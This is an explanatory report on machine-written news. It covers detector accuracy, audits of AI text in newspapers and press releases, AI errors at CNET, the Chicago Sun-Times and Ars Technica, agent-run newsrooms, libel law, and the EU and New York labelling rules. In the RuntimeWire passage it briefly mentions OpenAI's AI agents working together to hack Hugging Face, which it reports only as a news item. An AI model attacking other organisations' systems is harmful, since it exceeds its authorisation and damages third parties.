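Detectors miss machine-written text more often than they falsely flag human writing. In Epoch AI's tests, which did not include news, three detectors caught nearly everything that language models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. In the study of scientific abstracts, Pangram's miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten the text. A count of AI-written text in newspapers could therefore fall simply because reporters had switched to a newer model.

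Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, and Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, each caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, another general-purpose model, and $376 with Pangram.

### AI text in American newspapers

Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers and ran them through the detector Pangram 2.0. It labelled 5.2 percent of them AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, or 9.1 percent in total. The newspapers were not a random sample, because the researchers started with 6,175 web addresses and kept only the roughly one quarter that worked and had an active feed of new articles.

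| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | over 15% each |
| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

A minority of small papers had very high rates of flagged articles, which raised the average for small papers. The medians were closer, at 2.9 percent of articles for small papers and 1.75 percent for large ones.

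At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of other articles. Most of the opinion writers with flagged articles were occasional contributors, while veteran columnists had almost none.

Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two prohibited it.

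The researchers also ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human-written. Pangram's near-perfect record on old opinion pieces suggests that most of these disagreements were GPTZero's errors.

### Template stories in the count

Pangram flagged 81 percent of the weather stories from Advance Publications, which owns sites such as NJ.com. Advance has published automated weather alerts since late 2023. United Robots produces them from National Weather Service data, which it checks for updates every minute. The company calls its method "rules-based AI" and distinguishes it from generative AI (United Robots, 2023 slides). An expert in each language writes a "language tree" of phrases and conditions, according to the Reuters Institute's *How a local paper in Argentina uses AI*.

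Pangram was probably flagging template text at least some of the time. This is the closest thing to a field test of a detector on template news, and the template text doesn't seem to have passed as human writing. But nobody has checked which of the flagged stories came from United Robots, and Advance may also have used language models to write about the weather. Russell and colleagues describe Advance as one of several groups that "churn out LLM-generated articles", which would be the wrong description of the alerts.

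Template weather stories hardly affect the overall share of articles that Pangram flagged. Weather stories made up 0.76 percent of the sample, or about 1,400 articles. Even if all of them were template text and Pangram had flagged every one, excluding them would still leave more than 8 percent of the sample flagged. Sport is a bigger uncertainty, because it made up 11 percent of the sample and template recaps are common there too.

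The researchers nearly found the weather template by accident when they searched for articles with very similar wording to see how often newspapers republish each other's work. The AP was the most frequent name in the results, as expected of a wire service. "Advance Local Weather Alerts" came fourth, with 404 appearances. Some of those were presumably copies, since Advance's sites share articles, but alerts from one template would also look alike.

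### How many accusations would be wrong

Even a small false positive rate can produce many wrong accusations, because people still write most news articles. Suppose that 9 percent of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector catches 90 percent of them.

| | 1% false positive rate | 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles flagged (90% of 900) | 810 | 810 |
| Human-written articles flagged (out of 9,100) | 91 | 455 |
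| All accusations | 901 | 1,265 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 10% | 36% |

If the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written articles, more than a third of the accused writers would be innocent.

The result also depends on where the articles come from. If only 1.7 percent are machine-written, as at the large papers, the detector catches 153 of them. With a 1 percent false positive rate, it also flags 98 human articles, so 39 percent of the articles it flags are human-written. A 5 percent false positive rate raises that share to 76 percent.

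Pangram's error rate is much lower than either of these, at 0.1 percent. With that rate, the first calculation gives nine false flags out of 819. But at the three national papers, where Pangram flagged only 0.7 percent of news articles, about one flag in seven would be false. An editor there should want more evidence than a flag before confronting a reporter.

Errors matter less for counting articles than for accusing people, because researchers can correct a total. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement instead of a label, and describes a standard correction that other researchers have applied to Pangram's results:

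> true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of machine text caught − false positive rate)

If Pangram catches 90 percent of machine text and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the 9.1 percent that Russell and colleagues found implies a true share of 10 percent. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the true share would be 4.8 percent. This correction does not identify which articles the detector got wrong.

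### Counts from 2026

Russell's team continues its audit on a public website. In June 2026 it added articles up to the 12th and rescored the whole collection with Pangram 3.3, according to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025). The announcement did not give a new overall share.

Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 1,000 more recent news articles, and it labelled 812 of them human. The remainder, roughly 19 percent, is twice the 2025 share, but the researchers chose the articles to compare detectors, so the figure is not an estimate for newspapers in general.

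A separate study, summarised in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), used several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles. It also found the heaviest AI use at local and college outlets, and it found AI text more often in introductions than in conclusions.

*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that language models had rewritten about 2.5 percent of news at three Turkish outlets. The researchers trained their own detector, and if it had a false positive rate of 2 percent, errors would account for most of the 2.5 percent.

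AI text is much more common in press releases. In *Half of Press Releases Now Use AI* (2026), written for Pangram, Aerts reports that 48 percent of English releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, up from 22 percent in August 2025. PR Newswire distributes company announcements, including earnings releases, to newsrooms and financial terminals.

Over the full year, Pangram flagged 61,523 of 178,672 releases as containing AI text, but labelled three-quarters of those mixed. It classified 8.5 percent of all releases as fully AI-generated, and one marketing business, HelloNation, issued about one in seven of them. In banking and financial services, 25 percent of releases contained AI text and 7 percent were fully AI-generated.

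Pangram has an obvious interest in these figures because it sells software that detects AI text. Its annual revenue grew 35-fold in a year, according to The Decoder, and it raised $9 million from investors in July, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). But in at least one case, Pangram's estimate was lower than an academic team's. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* reports that the team, using a different method, found that AI probably wrote nearly a quarter of corporate releases in data up to September 2024. Pangram rescanned the study's PR Newswire releases and concluded that the team had overestimated.

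AI text in press releases can get into articles that reporters write themselves. Russell and colleagues checked longer quotations separately and found AI-written ones in 3.4 percent of the articles with human-written text. The reporters may not have known that the people they quoted had used AI.

### Mixed text and editing

Many journalists use AI to edit their work, and detectors often misclassify human writing that has been edited this way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent, although people had done the research and written the originals.

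Whether these flags are errors depends on the definition of AI prose. Desai and colleagues include any text that has passed through a language model, even if the model changed only 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives rose sharply when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI. Russell and colleagues also counted mixed articles as AI, and these made up 43 percent of the articles they flagged.

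The more an editor rewrites a machine-written story, the less of the model's wording is left to detect. A detector's label also can't show what kind of help the writer had. A reporter who had a model tidy their story may get the same label as one who tidied a story the model wrote.

When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 100 human-written articles into Spanish, Pangram still labelled 96 of the translations human. The AP's Spanish translations might therefore pass as human work if the AP stopped labelling them. Its AI-suggested headlines are even harder to detect, because Pangram 4 is not meant for texts under 50 words.

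### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is a signal that the software adds when it produces a text, so that nobody has to guess later whether a machine wrote it. The product code on the AP's baseball recaps was a simple provenance mark, but a website that copied only the text would lose it.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. One common method uses a secret key to favour about half of the possible words at each point. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, give or take seven. If the passage has 130, it almost certainly came from the marked model. Claude now adds a watermark to its text, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back from releasing similar technology, saying it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI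 to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

Watermarks of this kind work poorly on earnings stories because the names and figures are fixed and AP style determines much of the other wording. If a model could freely choose only 20 words in a story, an unmarked version would have about ten favoured words, give or take two. A marked version with the same bias as before would have 13, which could easily happen by chance. The watermark, like a template, would become clear only across many stories.

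A missing watermark proves little, because not every model adds one and Wordsmith does not need a language model. A watermark shows only that a model supplied the words. If the AP used a model that adds watermarks for a Spanish translation, the watermark could not show whether an editor had checked the translation against the English.

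## Who answers for machine-written news

A watermark or a detector can at best show what produced a text, but readers who find a mistake also need to know who will correct it. There was little doubt that the AP would do so for its earnings stories, although in most cases nobody there had read them before publication. The AP published them under its own name, its editors were responsible for the rules, and the disclosure line named the companies behind the software and the data. When the Netflix story turned out to be wrong, the AP corrected it as it would any other.

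Other publishers have since kept parts of this arrangement and dropped others. In each case, the main questions are who checked, signed and corrected the story, and how anyone noticed the fault.

### Mistakes at other publishers

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance articles drafted by a language model under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers learned about the software only if they moved the cursor over the byline, which brought up a note that also said an editor had checked the article. An online marketer spotted the note in January 2023, and the news site Futurism reported it and looked for errors in the articles.

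One article said that $10,000 deposited at 3 percent annual interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. That would be the balance at the end of the year, including $300 in interest. CNET then reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a few had needed substantial corrections. Others had transposed numbers or incomplete company names, and some had phrases too close to other people's writing.

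In principle, CNET had a stronger safeguard than the AP, since an editor was supposed to check every article. But the model wrote each article from scratch, so it could get a calculation right in one and wrong in the next. CNET eventually took responsibility for its articles, but only after outsiders pointed out errors.

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The invented titles included *Tidewater Dreams*, credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same list, which came in a supplement from King Features, a company that sells ready-made features to newspapers. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used a language model to compile the list and admitted that he had not checked the result.

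The list had no byline, and no editor at the *Sun-Times* had reviewed it. Readers discovered the error and posted pictures of the page online. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers they would not have to pay for it.

The *Sun-Times* at first pointed out that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the list, but readers had bought the *Sun-Times*, and most had no reason to know what King Features was. Papers that run AP earnings stories also publish text they have not checked, because they trust the supplier. The reading list was published because the paper trusted the syndicate, which trusted a writer who had trusted the software.

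In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained invented quotations. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, noticed that it quoted him saying things he had never said. One of the reporters had used AI tools to pull quotations from Shambaugh's blog and ended up with a paraphrase in quotation marks. The article had two reporters' names on it, and Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, signed the retraction. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the *New York Times* similarly published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as if it were a quotation.

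Tobitt also describes how the *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. The editors suspected nothing until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* had caught a fake freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way in 2025, through the bill rather than the writing.

Faults of this kind came to light through a marketer, some readers, the man misquoted and an invoice. Mistakes that editors catch before publication never become news, so this list cannot show how often review works. It does show that a publisher needs an easy way for outsiders to report errors, even if an editor reads everything.

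### Newsrooms run by AI agents

Some new outlets have handed most of the work to AI agents. A database lists about 30 such outlets worldwide, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026).

Ryan Merket, a technologist, founded one of them, RuntimeWire, in the United States in May 2026. At a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed details of how its AI agents had worked together to hack another AI company, Hugging Face. Merket saw the disclosure in a live transcript, decided it was news and fed it to the system. The system's agents compared it with official materials and earlier records of the incident. The first version of the story was online about six minutes later, and RuntimeWire beat *Wired* by three hours with no one at the conference.

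Merket's name is on every RuntimeWire story. Although a byline normally identifies the writer, this one identifies the person who will answer for the story. Graefe and colleagues had worried about publishers putting human names on automated articles. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that the outlets in Kahn's article all label their AI-generated work, which makes the practice at RuntimeWire less misleading than it sounds.

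The Italian site Redazione Zero goes further. Each morning, two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, separately gather the news. The system chooses the stories and writes them under a public charter, and other AI systems check the facts and can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not choose, read or approve stories before they appear. He told Kahn that he bears the consequences of the system's decisions.

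Salmeri has therefore kept the system away from the subjects most likely to cause serious harm. The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosages, and anything that could identify a child. Readers can challenge an article and get a reply within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections. The site has published four corrections, including one for a fact-check that it had misinterpreted. So few could mean that the site makes few mistakes or that few people read it closely enough to complain.

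This is close to what the AP does with its earnings stories. The big difference is that Wordsmith could only follow its rules, while a language model may not follow the instructions in Salmeri's charter.

Other outlets in the group have people do more of the checking. Olivier Robichaud, the editor-in-chief and only human employee of *Journal Métro* in Montreal, verifies every draft. Nicholas De Leon of the *Tucson Daily Brief* in Arizona lets routine summaries of other sites' feeds go out automatically but edits and fact-checks every report on a town hall meeting, according to Abu-Fadel. The AP made a similar division in 2014 between about 300 big companies and the rest.

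A language model drafted Abu-Fadel's own article. The byline is "The Copilot", but the page names Abu-Fadel as editor, so a reader with a complaint would know whom to write to. A note at the end explains the process.

### Libel when nobody wrote the sentence

All of these corrections were voluntary. Someone whose reputation has suffered from a false story can also sue for libel. In the United States, they generally have to show that the publisher made a false statement of fact about them to other people, that the statement harmed them, and that the publisher was at fault.

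The level of fault required depends on who is suing. Private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

Both tests were made for people who write and edit. In *Libel by Algorithm?* (2019), Lewis, Sanders and Carmody examined what happens when no person does that work. Automated journalism then still mostly meant turning structured data into stories. They warned that establishing fault would be complicated, and that news organisations could not rely on the defences that had protected Google and similar companies. US law shields websites from liability for information provided by others, but a publisher would have trouble arguing that a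 story written by its own software came from somebody else.

Suppose an analyst fills in the wrong field, and an automated story then says that Harlow Tool, the imaginary company from section one, has defaulted on its loans. Nobody at the news agency read the story, so nobody there knew it was false. If Harlow counted as a public figure, it would have a hard time proving actual malice. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the paper did not "know" an advertisement was false merely because articles in its own files contradicted it. The people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to know. By the same reasoning, Harlow could not prove actual malice merely by finding the correct figure in the agency's computers. It would have a better case if editors had already discovered the fault and kept publishing.

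The actual malice standard gives editors an incentive not to read machine-written stories before publishing them. An editor who doubts a story and publishes it anyway has created evidence of actual malice, while an editor who never opens it has not. Negligence creates the opposite incentive, because a court can ask whether a careful publisher would have sent out the story unread.

That is easier to argue about when a template produced the sentence. Harlow's lawyers could find the rule behind the sentence, the person who wrote the rule and any earlier complaints about it. They could also ask why the software had no check for unusual values. A language model has no such rule, so the argument would be about whether the publisher should have relied on the model and how well the publisher had tested it.

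Newspapers that republished the story would probably not be liable, because many American states protect a paper that runs a story from a reputable news agency if the paper had no reason to doubt it. The claim would therefore be against the agency.

In May 2025, an American court ruled on a chatbot's false statement in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it.

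The judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact, because ChatGPT had shown Riehl a warning that it could be wrong. The judge also found that Walters had suffered no damage and had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, since the company had worked to reduce such errors and told users about them.

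News publishers would struggle to use the argument about warnings, because people read the news to find out what happened. The negligence reasoning would help them more, since they could point to their testing and checks. If Riehl had published the claim, Walters could have sued Riehl's website, which had no comparable warning to rely on.

German courts have had less trouble deciding who was responsible. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled on a case against an online service that used software to publish notices from official company registers. The software had attached a notice to the wrong company, so the site reported that a healthy business was about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The court held the operator responsible because it had chosen to publish through the software, even though no person had handled the entry. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg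 issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, over a false statement about how the campaign group Campact is funded.

The Kiel case is the closer match to the AP's earnings stories, since it involved structured data and rule-based software. It was easier to decide than an American libel suit because the company wanted an order to stop the false statement, which German courts can grant without finding anybody negligent.

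### The European rule on labels

Libel law applies only after a story has harmed someone, but the EU's AI Act requires some machine-written stories to carry a label from the start. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text that is published to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The disclosure must be clear and reach readers by the time they first see the text, so a line at the bottom like the AP's might come too late. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

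The publishers' duty to disclose has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act left that date unchanged, but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and gave companies with AI systems already on the market some extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

Publishers can leave the label off text that has been through "human review or editorial control" if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Salmeri clearly accepts responsibility for Redazione Zero but does not review its stories. The site labels them, but it would qualify for the exemption only if its charter and automatic checks count as editorial control. That reading seems too broad, since it would exempt almost any publisher with written rules.

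Wordsmith, the software behind the AP's earnings stories, may not be an "AI system" under the Act, which defines one as a system that infers from its input how to generate its output. According to the Act's introduction, this should not include systems based on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. Software that subtracts an estimate from a result and picks "beat" or "missed" fits that description well.

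The same introduction does, however, count "knowledge-based" methods as AI if they draw inferences from knowledge that people have encoded, and Patterson's rules do encode a business reporter's knowledge. But Wordsmith mostly applied those rules to one set of figures at a time and produced only conclusions that its authors had written out in advance. It therefore very probably falls outside the Act, even though the AP describes its automated stories as AI.

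### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed a bill on the same subject in early June 2026. The Senate voted 53 to 7 for it and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The bill would take effect on the sixtieth day after becoming law, which would be 1 March 2027 if she signed it on the last day.

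The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a label at the top of the page for news that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The bill would apply to anything accessible in New York, which on its face includes an Italian website.

The bill would not require a label on template stories. It defines generative AI as models that are "self-supervised" (they learn patterns from raw data that people have not labelled) and that imitate that data. Wordsmith did not learn from examples, so the AP could drop the disclosure line from its earnings stories without breaking this law.

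The bill also exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so the exemption would cover text to which a person had made a large enough creative contribution. This is quite different from the European test. An editor who spent an hour checking an AI summary against the original and found nothing to change would have reviewed it by the European standard, but would have added nothing that copyright protects. If an editor instead rewrote an AI draft in livelier language without checking the facts, New York would probably not require a label.

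| Story | EU AI Act | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| AP earnings story that nobody read | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| AI summary that an editor checked and left unchanged | No label | Label |
| AI draft that an editor checked and heavily rewrote | No label | Probably no label |
| AI draft that an editor rewrote without checking the facts | Depends on what counts as review | Probably no label |
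| AI story that nobody read | Label, if on a matter of public interest | Label |

The entries apply if the publisher accepts editorial responsibility for each story. Courts have not yet settled most of these points, so the table gives the likely reading of the two texts.

A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If every story counted as a separate offence, a publisher that sent out 4,000 unlabelled AI stories in a quarter could owe nearly $20 million:

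> $1,000 + (3,999 × $5,000) = $19,996,000

The attorney general could also ask a court to order a publisher to stop, without having to prove that anyone had suffered harm.

In November Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. She objected that it applied to all generative AI "regardless of context", including artistic work, and might conflict with free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower, so that objection does not apply to it directly, but it regulates the press, which has especially strong constitutional protection.

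### Mandatory labels or publisher responsibility

Supporters of mandatory labels argue that publishers will not label consistently if labelling is voluntary. Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative about newsrooms' internal AI guidelines, saying that newsrooms "can change them at will". The evidence supports Schleuss, since hardly any of the flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined disclosed the use of AI. A law would also help honest publishers, who now risk looking less trustworthy than competitors that don't disclose their use of AI.

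In the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, the bill's sponsors say it will restore trust in professional journalism. The experiments with bylines give little support for this, since labels either made no difference or slightly lowered readers' opinion of the labelled story. Labels might raise trust in unlabelled stories if readers believed that everyone was obeying the law.

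Opponents of mandatory AI disclosure in the United States rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the government can require disclosures more easily in advertising than in news. He thinks that making journalists disclose their use of one technology but not others forces them to take a side in a public controversy. *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

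The comparison with *Tornillo* is imperfect because Florida had made newspapers give space to their opponents' arguments, while New York would require one factual sentence about how the publisher produced its own story. A stronger objection is that the state would have to investigate newsrooms to enforce the rule. The New York State Broadcasters Association warns that the attorney general could examine any newsroom to see whether a story needed a label, and the bill would let the attorney general issue subpoenas.

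To enforce the law, the attorney general would probably need reporters' drafts and records of what they had typed into their AI tools, because a detector cannot establish how much of a story a person wrote, particularly after editing. Those records could identify confidential sources. An official who disliked a newspaper's coverage would have a reason to ask for them, even if no penalty followed.

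The word "substantially" is also a problem. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asks whether it covers research or polishing grammar. The copyright exemption settles some of these cases, but reporters have to apply one of the less certain areas of copyright law on deadline. A cautious publisher might label everything, including stories where AI only corrected the punctuation, and readers would learn very little from the label.

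The alternative is to leave the choice of tools to publishers and hold them responsible for the result. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association known mainly for its code of ethics, took this approach in a draft revision of the code published in August 2026. Under the draft, journalists are "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used". According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), the committee left out the term "AI" so that the code would not date quickly. The society planned to put the draft to its annual convention in October.

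This approach avoids defining "substantially", and it covers template stories, which both the EU and New York appear to leave out. It also deals directly with accuracy. Readers would not have learned from a label on CNET's article that the interest was $300. Under the draft code, the editor who approved the article would be as responsible for the error as if a reporter had made it.

But the code is voluntary and unenforceable, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), and many of the people it is meant to influence don't belong to the society. Libel law gives publishers a stronger reason to be careful, but only about mistakes that damage someone's reputation. Ten imaginary novels and a wrong sum about a savings account mislead readers, but they don't harm anyone's reputation enough to support a promising lawsuit.

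Responsibility also depends on people finding the errors. Someone who knows that nobody read a story before publication has good reason to check its figures before acting on them. A statement that no editor checked the story would therefore be more useful than one saying that AI helped write it. The European exemption comes closest to this, because a publisher can omit the AI label only if it reviews the text and takes responsibility for it. Outsiders can't verify that review unless the publisher keeps a record of who read the story and when.
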